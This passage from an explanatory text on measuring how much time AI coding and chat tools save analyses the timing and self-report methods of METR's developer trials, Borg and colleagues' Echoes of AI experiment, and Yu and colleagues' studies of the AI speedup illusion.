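Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. AI was allowed on 136 of the tasks and not allowed on the other 110. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

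Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before each coin flip, the developers had forecast how long the task would take with and without AI, and their forecasts implied that AI would reduce the time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning expected reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

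The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In a sample of screen recordings, developers prompted no AI model on 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and they used AI on about 6% of the tasks where it was forbidden. Both make the two groups of tasks more alike. If AI has the same proportional effect wherever people use it, the slowdown from using it would be about 25%.

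### Logged minutes and estimated savings

Both the 19% slowdown and the 20% saving come from what developers reported about themselves, but they answer different questions.

For each task, developers logged the time until they submitted their code for review and the time they spent on changes after the first review. They were to count active time only. Someone who waited three days for a review and then made changes for 20 minutes would log 20 minutes.

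The estimated saving comes from one exit-survey question that covered all of a developer's tasks. Developers entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow. To answer, they had to imagine doing the assisted tasks without AI.

Errors in the logs are unlikely to explain the contradiction. A true saving of 20% is a time ratio of 1.25, and the logs gave 0.84. The reporting-error formula shows that, to turn 1.25 into 0.84, developers would have had to log all their assisted time but leave out a third of their unassisted time. The screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the logs, which rules out an error of that size.

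The developers ranked tasks fairly well by how much AI would help, but they overestimated the saving on all of them. On tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. For the second trial, this suggests that the tasks people refuse to do without AI are ones where it helps more than usual.

### What the recordings can check

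METR had people label what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of all the hours worked, at a resolution of about ten seconds. The labels show how developers divided their time, but the comparison with the logs uses only the total length of each recording.

Developers recorded their own screens, so this comparison misses any work that they neither recorded nor logged. Many did not record small changes after a review. Developers were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when AI was allowed. A recording's total length includes idle minutes, so its agreement with the logs suggests that developers logged those minutes as work.

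Close agreement on average can also hide large errors on single tasks. Before analysing the labels, Becker and colleagues removed recordings that were partly broken, showed cheating, or differed in length from the logged time by more than 20%, which left 74 of 128. They don't say how many they removed for each reason, so the logged times could have been off by more than 20% for up to 54 tasks. Such errors bias the time ratio only if they differ on average between the arms.

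### Choices in the analysis

When the trial ended, 27 tasks had not been through review, so nobody knew how much work they still needed. Becker and colleagues filled in the average for each arm, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. They also tried two extreme assumptions, giving the unreviewed tasks in one arm an hour of further work and those in the other arm none. The slowdown was 23% when the hour went to the assisted arm and 14% when it went to the unassisted arm. (The paper lists the two figures in the opposite order, but adding time to assisted tasks can only increase the slowdown.)

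Stopping the clock when developers submitted their code would not have changed the result much either. The raw averages come to roughly 135 minutes with AI and 101 without, a difference of 34%. Excluding the time after review would reduce the difference to about 30%.

The choice of average matters more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's public data and got four answers from the same 246 tasks:

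| Calculation | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Geometric means, adjusted for forecasts (METR's main result) | +19% |
| Geometric means, unadjusted | +23% |
| Ordinary means, adjusted for forecasts | +24% |
| Ordinary means, unadjusted | +34% |

The adjustment lowers the figures because the assisted tasks were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the unassisted tasks. The coin flips produced this difference by chance, so the adjusted figures are better.

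Neither of the two adjusted figures is wrong, since one describes a typical task and the other the total hours. They differ here because assisted times were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.66 on the logarithmic scale after adjustment, compared with 0.60. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, a wider spread raises the ordinary mean relative to the geometric mean by a factor of

exp((0.66² − 0.60²)/2) = 1.04

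Multiplying 1.19 by 1.04 gives about 1.23, close to the 24% that Lijo found directly.

The small number of developers leaves some doubt about the direction of the effect. Lijo recalculated the interval for the main result by leaving out one developer at a time, a method that works well with few participants. The new interval runs from −0.2% to +41.6% and just includes zero, which METR's own interval narrowly excludes.

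An average slowdown also doesn't show how often AI helped. Each task was done only once, so nobody can compare its assisted time with its unassisted time. Lijo calculated that the data are compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3% or as many as 82% of tasks.

### The two-hour request and the missing tasks

METR asked developers to choose tasks of no more than two hours, or to split longer ones. The limit applied to how long developers expected a task to take, and nobody stopped them when one ran over, so the times are not right-censored, unlike those in the CORE-Bench experiment. But the request changed which tasks were in the trial, and one developer described them as coming from "the small end" of the usual work.

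Splitting can also take away an advantage of AI. If an agent could do an eight-hour job in one go, but the developer splits it into four tasks and a coin flip decides whether AI is allowed on each, AI will be allowed on only two of them on average. But small, well-defined tasks may suit both AI and expert programmers, so Becker and colleagues consider the overall direction unclear. Within the trial, there was no sign that AI helped more with longer tasks. Lijo estimates that the ratio of assisted to unassisted time rose by about 4% when the forecast time doubled, with an interval from a 7% fall to a 17% rise. This is weak evidence about jobs of a day or more, because the request excluded them.

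Developers also decided when a task was finished, and they may have done more on each task when they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and more code does not necessarily mean more work done. Developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which counts against extra work as an explanation for the slowdown.

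The analysis compares only finished tasks. It leaves out seven unassisted and six assisted tasks that developers ran out of time to finish, and another 24 that they deliberately dropped, 11 of them because they were too hard.

By a rough calculation, including the 13 tasks that developers didn't get to would lower the slowdown from 19% to about 16% if each would have taken four times as long as its forecast suggests. The slowdown would fall because the unassisted arm lost a slightly larger share of its tasks. Developers also dropped 11 tasks as too hard. If all 11 had been unassisted and would also have taken four times as long, including them would reduce the slowdown to about 5%. But that is an extreme case. The developers said that they hadn't dropped tasks because of the AI rule, and Becker and colleagues reviewed the tasks and found no sign that they had.

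### Objections to the first trial

Some critics and participants have objected to parts of the design. One objection is that hourly pay rewards slow work. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each finished task, but thought developers might split tasks into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Hourly pay would distort the time ratio only if developers prolonged their assisted work more than their unassisted work, and there is no obvious reason they would.

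Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that the developers had too little practice with AI. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers did not improve noticeably over their first 30 to 50 hours of using it. At first, the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then reported having over 100 hours, and the speedup disappeared when both were included.

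In a reply on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, a METR author adds that people with a lot of AI experience may get worse at programming without it. A trial with such people would find a larger speedup even if AI helped them no more than before, so it is unclear whose unassisted speed is the right baseline.

Several developers said that being in a trial led them to use AI where it didn't help. The slowdown was larger among those who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible, but the groups are too small for a firm conclusion. One participant admitted to often browsing social media while the AI worked and continuing well after it finished, though less so during the trial. Another found that the screen recording made it easier to stay focused. Both arms were recorded, but recording may have helped more in whichever arm offered more chances to get distracted.

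The objection that mattered most in the end was about the choice of tasks. One participant kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. This developer also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have saved more time, because they were harder to describe in advance. Becker and colleagues had recognised a similar risk, that people who rely heavily on AI might not sign up, but no developer raised this during recruitment.

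### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first, and completed more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR reduced the pay to $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval | Time ratio |
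|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The change from +19% to −18% within a year is weaker evidence of progress than it appears, because the first figure includes six developers who didn't return and both of the later intervals include zero. Lijo estimates that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks if times vary as much as in the first trial, so even 800 are too few to detect an effect that small. For the returning developers, total hours fell by 25%, compared with 18% for a typical task.

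*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls METR's new data an unreliable signal. METR's researchers think AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but they base this largely on conversations with participants. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest "material acceleration". Neither group's result is distinguishable from no effect, so that conclusion depends on the argument that the trial missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

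### Developers and tasks that stayed out

METR (2026) reports that in its second trial, a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them for tasks they chose themselves. The lower pay probably contributed, since developers received less for giving up the tool.

These refusals change whom the result describes, but they don't bias the comparison for the people who took part, because they happened before random assignment. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time for 70 of 100 developers and 40% for the other 30, an average of 15.5%. If 20 of those 30 refuse to join, the average among the remaining 80 is 9.4%, and a perfectly run trial would produce that figure.

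This assumes that the people who refuse are the ones who benefit most. They certainly have high expectations of AI, but the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong. A developer might also refuse because working without AI is tedious, even if it takes no longer. Still, the developers in the first trial could tell which tasks suited AI better, so METR's view that refusals lower the estimate is reasonable.

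Withheld tasks can have a larger effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% on each. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. If the developer withholds those two, the measured saving is 10%. Across all ten tasks, AI would reduce the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%, or 42% if the analyst averages the logarithms of the times, as METR does. Real developers may have withheld far fewer hours, because the 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks.

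It is also unclear whether the two long tasks should count in full. Without AI, the developer might never have spent 20 hours on either of them, in which case the 18 hours were saved on work that wouldn't otherwise exist. In its report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) notes a related difficulty with both trials. Developers chose tasks knowing that they might or might not have AI, so their lists probably mix what they would do with it and what they would do without it.

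### Unassisted tasks left unfinished

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Unlike refusals and withheld tasks, this happened after randomisation, so it can bias the comparison even for the people and tasks in the trial.

Leaving out unfinished tasks probably makes AI look less useful, and can even reverse the result. Suppose four tasks would take one, one, two and eight hours by hand, and AI halves the time each one takes. If developers finish all the tasks with AI but give up on the eight-hour one without it, the finished tasks average 1.5 hours with AI and 1.33 without, so AI appears to slow developers down by 12.5%.

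The developers' forecasts can remove part of this bias. If the developer expected the long task to take eight hours, the regression already allows for its difficulty, so losing it adds little bias. The forecast doesn't correct the bias if the developer expected two hours and gave up when the task turned out to need eight.

The developer who finished no unassisted tasks would contribute nothing to an estimate that compares each developer only with themselves. METR's regression for the first trial adjusted for the forecasts but had no separate constant for each developer, so it also compared developers with each other. If the second analysis works the same way, it compares this developer's assisted tasks with other people's unassisted ones. The estimated saving would then be too high if this developer tends to take less time than forecast, and too low if they tend to take more.

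### One hour of work and fifteen minutes of attention

Some developers told METR that they found it hard to report their time when they used agents, because they often did unrelated work while an agent was running. Take a task that needs 50 minutes by hand. With an agent it takes an hour from the first instruction to the finished code, but needs only 15 minutes of the developer's attention. The developer spends the other 45 minutes on a second task. There are several defensible entries for the first task:

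| Time logged for the first task | Time ratio | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The full hour | 0.83 | 20% more time |
| Attention plus half the waiting time (37.5 minutes) | 1.33 | 25% less time |
| Attention only (15 minutes) | 3.33 | 70% less time |

Looking at the whole hour helps to choose between them. If the second task takes 45 minutes of uninterrupted work, the developer has finished both in 60 minutes instead of 95. Logging 15 minutes for the first task gives the same saving of 35 minutes. Logging the full hour for the first task and 45 minutes for the second would record 105 minutes of work in one hour.

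Logging only attention overstates the saving if the developer watches the agent work or if switching between tasks takes time. If answering the agent's questions makes the second task take ten minutes longer, the real saving is 25 minutes, not the 35 calculated from the first task's log. If the second task is an unassisted one in the same trial, those ten minutes also make working without AI look slower than it is.

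The first trial told developers to count active time, which would favour the 15-minute entry. But some developers may log the full hour and others only the time they spent paying attention, so the bias could go in either direction. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks. It will probably grow as more people run several agents at once.

A computer can divide the time by a fixed rule instead. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 Claude Code session records that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. The method divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts only once, even if the person was using several agents in it.

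If the developer in the example above types messages in three different ten-minute windows, the method counts 30 minutes for the first task, twice the time the developer actually spent on it. If the developer also directs a second agent in the same three windows, the total stays at 30 minutes but the work done may double. The rule avoids double counting, but it is crude because it counts ten minutes for a single short message and nothing for half an hour of reading code without typing.

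On this measure, staff would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long to do the work without AI. A language model estimated the time without AI, as there was no unassisted arm to measure it, and METR treats the result as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity. The person with the highest figure also ran the most agents, averaging at least 2.3 at a time compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. The same analysis suggests that a trial in which developers do one task at a time may understate what AI can do for them. But it covers only seven people, and those who ran more agents may simply have had more work suited to agents.

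### How much difference the missing cases could make

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to estimate how far the missing developers and tasks could have moved the result. It combined the returning and new developers and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The highest estimate for an individual developer was 25%.

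TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that both resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. The gap between the two kinds of task is 7 percentage points, so the missing tasks would have a saving of about 13%. Averaging this with the observed 6% gives 9.5%.
2. The missing developers would resemble the one with the highest saving, 25% on tasks like those in the trial and 32% on the missing ones, an average of 28.5%.
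3. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports from unrounded figures.

This is a sensitivity check, not a correction. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, partly because it gave a larger difference, and deliberately made choices that favoured high savings throughout. The analysis gives no margins of error, and the highest of more than 50 individual estimates is likely to be high partly by luck. But the missing cases may be unlike anything in the data. If many developers withheld tasks that take 20 hours by hand and two with AI, a saving of 90%, then even 32% is far too low for those tasks.

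### Replacing the unassisted arm

METR listed several ways to redesign the study. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but it would make the estimate less precise, and even more people might refuse to take part if they could be barred from AI for the whole trial. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from choosing their own.

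METR has since tried the last of these. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes (further trains) an existing AI model. Everyone had AI, but the researchers randomly assigned each person either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active time.

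People with Fable 5, the newer model, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8/4.4).

This design removes most of the problems of the second trial. Participants don't have to work without AI, can't withhold tasks, and all have a result when the time is up. Counting only active human time also settles in advance that minutes when only the AI is working are excluded, although someone still has to measure the active time accurately.

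However, the 1.8 compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the time saved by using AI instead of working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as working by hand, multiplying the two ratios would suggest that Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast. But the multiplication works only if both ratios refer to the same task and the same level of performance. As in the essay experiment with 10-minute and 30-minute limits, the ratio may also depend on the point at which the models are compared. People with Fable 5 might need one hour or three to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieve in four, giving a ratio of 4 or 1.3.

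## A programming trial that replaced clock times with participants' estimates

METR's developers logged their own minutes on each task. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) timed participants by computer, but almost half of them took breaks while the clock was running. The researchers later emailed those who had taken breaks to ask how long the work had really taken, and used their answers in place of the recorded times.

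### The two stages and their results

The experiment tested whether code written with AI is harder for the next programmer to change. Its 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked remotely on a small web application for finding recipes. In the first stage, some participants added a filter for total cooking time, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second stage, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for cost per serving. They were not allowed to use AI.

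In the first stage, Borg and colleagues did not assign AI at random but gave it to people who already liked it and used it habitually, so that participants would be more likely to follow the rules. The first-stage difference may therefore partly reflect who was in each group. For example, the unassisted group had more advanced Java programmers and fewer beginners, which by itself would make AI look less useful.

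| Comparison | Difference in time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, with AI or without | Median 30.7% shorter with AI | p = 0.0029 |
| First stage, habitual AI users (model estimate) | About 60% less with AI | 31% to 77% less |
| Second stage, AI-assisted code or other code | Medians of 136 and 173 minutes | 90 minutes less to 38 more, p = 0.56 |
| Second stage, code from habitual AI users (model estimate) | 12.6% less | 46% less to 33% more |

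The first-stage medians correspond to a time ratio of 1.44. If you picked one assisted and one unassisted participant at random, the assisted one would have been quicker about 71% of the time. For habitual users, the paper's summary gives a time saving of 55.9%, while its results section gives 60%. The journal version (Borg et al., 2026) has the same headline figures.

The second stage shows no clear difference. The medians are 37 minutes apart, but the person who received AI-assisted code was quicker in only about 54% of random pairs. The researchers wanted 128 people for this stage but got 75, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

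### How estimates replaced recorded times

The clock started when a participant gained access to their copy of the code and stopped when they submitted it, so it measured elapsed time. In the exit questionnaire, 73 of the 151 participants (48.3%) reported that they had not worked in one uninterrupted session. Borg and colleagues then went through these steps:

1. They emailed 71 of the 73. Two participants had declined follow-up questions.
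2. They also emailed people who reported a single session but had a recorded time of more than eight hours.
3. They asked for a best estimate in steps of 30 minutes. They received 67 estimates and used them instead of the recorded times.
4. The longest estimate was 15 hours, so they judged any remaining value above 16 hours unreasonable and removed it.

The removals they list by group add up to eight. The table shows these alongside the number of estimates in each group, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

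| Group | Solutions | Estimates used | Times removed | Recorded times kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, with AI | 39 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| First stage, without AI | 37 | 20 | 4 | 13 |
| Second stage, both groups | 75 | 28 | 3 | 44 |
| Total | 151 | 67 | 8 | 76 |

Of the three removals in the second stage, one was in the group with AI-assisted code and two were in the other group. In the analysis, 67 of the 143 times (47%) are self-reported.

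Some breaks probably remain in the data. At least six people who reported interruptions gave no estimate, and the trial used their recorded times unless these were over 16 hours. The eight-hour rule can also miss breaks. Someone who opened the code at 1 p.m. and did all the work between 6 and 8 p.m. would have a recorded time of seven hours. That person could truthfully report a single session, and nobody would ask about the other five hours.

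### Why the recorded times needed correcting

Suppose seven people need 90, 110, 130, 140, 150, 170 and 200 minutes. The one who needs 140 minutes stops for the night halfway through, so the computer records 14 hours.

| Average | With the 14-hour record | With the true 140 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 241 minutes | 141 minutes |
| Geometric mean | 177 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Median | 150 minutes | 140 minutes |

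One overnight break adds 100 minutes to the mean but only 10 to the median. Borg and colleagues compare medians, which protects their comparison against a few such records. But if the three quickest people had stopped overnight instead, the median would have been 200 minutes. Nearly half the participants reported interruptions, so even the medians of the recorded times could be far off. The model estimates, which are based on logarithms, are more sensitive to interruptions than the medians are.

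Breaks can also exaggerate the time AI saves, because longer jobs are more likely to include an overnight break. Suppose everyone starts at 7 p.m., stops at 10 p.m. and resumes at 9 a.m. A job that takes 2.5 hours with AI ends the same evening, while one that takes 3.5 hours without AI ends at 9:30 the next morning, 14.5 hours after it started. The job without AI takes 1.4 times as much working time but 5.8 times as much elapsed time.

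### What the estimates can get wrong

Rounding to the nearest half hour can change a time by up to 15 minutes, which is a quarter of a one-hour job but only 5% of a five-hour job. People who worked for 80 and 100 minutes would both report 90. These errors mostly cancel out over many people unless participants tend to round up, but they still make small differences harder to see. In the second stage, the upper confidence limits for the two medians are exactly 180 and 210 minutes, probably because so many times fall on half hours.

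Inaccurate memory is a bigger concern, because participants knew which group they were in. To join the assisted group, people had to agree that they used AI habitually and give favourable answers overall to questions about it, including whether it made them faster. If they remembered the task as quicker than it was, the estimated time saving would be too large.

The size of this error depends on the share of times in each group that are estimates. By the counts above, estimates make up half of the assisted times and 61% of the unassisted ones. If assisted people reported 10% too little and unassisted people 10% too much, the ratio of geometric means would be about 12% too high. If AI saved no time, a ratio of 1.44 would require assisted people to have reported about 72% of their true time and unassisted people about 139%. Errors that large seem unlikely, but smaller ones could account for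 part of the saving.

Borg and colleagues think that people generally overestimated their time, partly because breaks were still associated with longer times after estimates replaced the recorded ones. In the second stage, the times for participants who took breaks were 2.7 times as long as for those who didn't (interval 1.4 to 5.2). But accurate estimates could show the same difference, since people are more likely to take a break during a long job. If people did overestimate, the time saving would be slightly exaggerated, because a larger share of the unassisted group's times were estimates.

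Participants also had to decide what counted as working on the task. One experienced developer, who had not used Java for years, reported spending 12 to 16 hours studying, 2 to 4 hours getting the tests to pass, and 8 to 12 hours improving the code. The researchers excluded the studying and entered 13 hours, which they call a possible underestimate. Yet they say the slowest participant in the unassisted first-stage group took so long because of a need to read up on the basics of Java, so they apparently counted reading in that case. Another participant thought the code changes had taken less than five minutes, but the recorded time is an hour and a half.

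These participants gave a new total from memory, whereas the CORE-Bench evaluators corrected their timestamps by subtracting breaks. A total given from memory can be wrong by hours, a much larger error than the ten minutes added by forgetting to subtract a coffee break.

### Removing times above 16 hours

The 16-hour cut-off resembles a time limit chosen after the researchers had seen the data, except that the excluded work was finished and its recorded time could be almost entirely breaks. Excluding that work removes the participant from the analysis as well as the bad measurement.

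The cut-off also depended on one person's memory, because the researchers based it on the longest estimate. If they had counted the studying described above, that participant's total would have been 22 to 32 hours, and a 16-hour cut-off would have removed it.

Removing four unassisted times and only one assisted time could bias the first-stage comparison in either direction. If the four people were slow workers, removing them makes the unassisted group look too fast and the time saved look too small. If they were quick workers who left the task open over a weekend, removing them makes the unassisted group look too slow.

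Leaving out the four people has a limited effect on the median. With 33 unassisted times, the median is the 17th shortest. Putting back four very long times would move it to the 19th shortest of the original 33, and putting back four very short ones would move it to the 15th. The geometric mean, which is based on the average of the logarithms, could move more. If a typical unassisted time is three hours and all four people actually worked for 16 hours, including them would raise the geometric mean by about 20%.

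### Checks on the correction

Borg and colleagues point out that the two first-stage groups had almost the same number of estimates, 19 and 20. This is reassuring if people in both groups made the same kind of errors, but the counts are not evidence that they did. In the second stage, random assignment makes similar errors more likely, and nobody had used AI on the task, so their own experience of doing so could not have affected their memories.

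Their model of second-stage times also adjusts for whether people took breaks. It allows interrupted times to vary more than uninterrupted ones, so noisy estimates can have less influence on the result. But if harder code makes people work longer and therefore take more breaks, adjusting for breaks removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Repeating the analysis with only single-session participants has the same weakness. Suppose unassisted people need 90, 180, 270 and 360 minutes, AI cuts each of those times by a third, to 60, 120, 180 and 240 minutes, and everyone who works for more than 150 minutes takes a break. The single-session participants are then the unassisted person who needed 90 minutes and the assisted people who needed 60 and 120. Both groups average 90 minutes, so the analysis would show no saving. This check is still worth doing because it avoids memory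 errors, but a smaller saving would not prove that the estimates had created the original one.

Using only the recorded times also avoids memory errors and keeps every participant in the analysis, but it should overstate the time saved if longer jobs more often ran overnight. If the recorded times and the single-session times both gave a median ratio near 1.44, the estimates would be unlikely to explain the result.

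The researchers could repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 8, 12 and 24 hours and with none at all. They could also keep the people they removed by treating each recorded time as an upper limit, since nobody can work for longer than the time that has passed. They would enter a 40-hour record as "at most 40 hours" instead of deleting it. Survival methods can handle such times, which statisticians call left-censored.

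The recorded elapsed time is an upper limit on working time, so researchers can also use it to test the estimates. An estimate well above it must be wrong, unless the person counted preparation before opening the code. If someone took only short breaks, their estimate should be close to the recorded time. Comparing the two for these people would show whether assisted and unassisted participants made different errors. In a future trial, researchers could ask everyone for an estimate, including those who finished in one session, whose true times they would know.

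Borg and colleagues have published their cleaned data and analysis scripts, so anyone could run most of these checks if the data include the original recorded times.

### Logging activity automatically

A researcher could record what participants do instead of asking them to remember how long they worked. A program in the code editor could log each keystroke, opened file and test run, then count only the periods with activity. An overnight break would appear as a long gap, which the program could subtract.

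The records of submitted changes in this experiment are too sparse to show how long participants worked. In the second stage, the median participant saved changes to the project's history only two or three times. The time stamps show when a person saved their work, but not how much of the time between saves they spent programming.

Even with more detailed logs, researchers need a rule for how long a gap in activity must be to count as a break. A five-minute limit would exclude 20 minutes of thinking about a problem without typing, while a 30-minute limit would count a 20-minute coffee break as work.

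Like the terminal logs in the CORE-Bench experiment, an editor log would not record work done outside the editor, and people working without AI may do more of this work. One unassisted participant described reading one page after another on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Others struggled to install the right version of Java or set up a database. Only one of the 25 comments about such set-up problems came from someone using AI, although AI users made up about a quarter of participants.

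Suppose an unassisted programmer spends 110 minutes in the editor and 70 reading in a browser, while an assisted one spends 110 minutes in the editor and 15 in a browser. The true time ratio is 180/125 = 1.44. An editor log would give a ratio of 110/110 = 1, missing the 55 minutes saved by asking the assistant instead of searching the web. Logging the browser and the command line too would recover most of the missing time, but it would intrude more on people's privacy and still leave out time spent thinking with pen and paper.

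Logs can complement participants' accounts but not fully replace them. METR (2026) plans to study detailed transcripts of AI use alongside questionnaires. For an experiment like this one, a timer with start, pause and stop buttons would be simpler to add. Participants could mark breaks as they happened, and the researchers could check the activity log for forgotten pauses and ask about them the same day.

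## Asking people how much time AI saves

Borg and colleagues asked participants how long a task had taken. Many surveys instead ask how much time the AI tool saved. Employers and governments use these estimates to describe the value of AI in ordinary work, but they are often badly wrong.

### Why a saving is harder to judge than a duration

To estimate how much time AI saved, people subtract the time a task took from the time they think it would have taken without AI. Small errors in these two times can produce a large error in the saving. For example, if a job takes 50 minutes with the tool and would have taken 60 without it, someone who estimates 45 and 66 minutes is wrong by 10% each time, but calculates a saving of 21 minutes when the true saving is 10.

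People may also count time saved on work they would never have done by hand, such as building an interactive dashboard. METR therefore tried to separate speed from value in an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR designed two of the value questions to get roughly equivalent answers, but the answers still differed noticeably.

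### Predicted and measured times on short tasks

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted times with measured ones in a preregistered study of 1,237 people. The study used 24 short tasks, six each for finding information, processing it, following a procedure and creating text. Some were easy, such as naming one Olympic medallist, and others were harder, such as naming ten.

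The researchers used separate samples for predictions and measurements, because people who have already seen a task may do it faster. In the prediction sample, 401 people read the tasks and predicted how long each would take them alone and with help. The helper was an AI model for some people and another participant, described as highly intelligent, for others. The completion sample of 836 people did the tasks alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window, while a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

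People expected AI to save them 69 seconds per task, but the measured times with and without it did not differ significantly overall. Almost all of the error came from underestimating how long tasks with AI would take. Those tasks took 58 seconds longer than predicted (95% interval about 41 to 75 seconds), while tasks without AI took 2.5 seconds less than predicted, a difference that could easily be chance.

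The unassisted forecasts were accurate on average partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. People underestimated their time by 29 seconds on tasks that involved processing information and overestimated it by 24 seconds on tasks that involved creating text. With a different mix of tasks, their average forecast could have been wrong.

AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, but no time on the easy ones. It made only three of the 24 tasks significantly faster: finding ten synonyms for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text. On a logic exercise, people predicted that AI would save 136 seconds, but those who used it took 111 seconds longer. GPT-4o tended to give long, technical answers to this exercise that took a long time to read.

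People expected help from an intelligent person to save only 17 seconds, a quarter of what they expected from AI. Yu and colleagues conclude that the bias is specific to AI. But nobody in the study did the tasks with a human helper, so there is no measured time to show whether people judge human help accurately.

The researchers suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. Participants with AI rated the work 0.6 points less demanding on a seven-point scale, although it took them about as long. This mistake could well affect the estimates people give after using a tool. It explains the predictions less directly, because the people who made them could only draw on earlier experience with AI.

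### Choosing AI for simple tasks

A companion paper by Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *The efficiency-gain illusion*, reports three experiments with 2,691 people in total. One is a larger version of the same comparison, in which 600 people made predictions and 1,001 did the tasks:

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
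| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Time ratio | 2.29 | 1.09 |

On the easy tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower (70 seconds instead of 60). Writing the prompt alone took an average of 49 seconds across all tasks. People in the AI group had to send at least one prompt for every task, even to add 27 and 56, so these times measure the effect of using AI, not of having access to it.

Many people choose to use AI for such tasks anyway. In another of the experiments, 498 people could choose whether to use AI, and they used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group had said they would prefer to use it on 33%. For easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. The chat window was directly below the answer box, which may explain part of the gap.

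In the third experiment, with 592 people, those who chose AI for easy tasks took 7 seconds longer than those who didn't. Slower people may be more likely to ask for help, which could explain part of the difference. The 10-second slowdown is better evidence of how much AI slows people down because the researchers assigned AI at random.

Using AI did not correct the error. People who had just done two tasks with AI used it on 44.5% of the next tasks, while those who had worked alone used it on 27.7%. The people who had used AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. If this also happens over longer periods, frequent users could overestimate their time savings the most. However, in the first study, people who used AI more often did not make larger errors.

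All of these tasks take less than five minutes, so the results may not apply to longer work. Spending 49 seconds on a prompt adds about 50% to a 94-second task, but less than 1% to a two-hour job. The participants were also online workers with little personal stake in the results, and office workers may use AI differently.

The researchers excluded incorrect and low-effort answers, which made up 6.3% of unassisted and 4.0% of assisted responses in the first study. This can bias a comparison in the same way as dropping unfinished attempts, but the effect here is probably small, because with average times like those in the table, adding the excluded answers back at five minutes each would change the difference between the arms by about 4 seconds.

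A more important limitation is that the predictions came before the work. Surveys usually ask people about savings after they have used a tool.

### Estimates and measured times in the same office tasks

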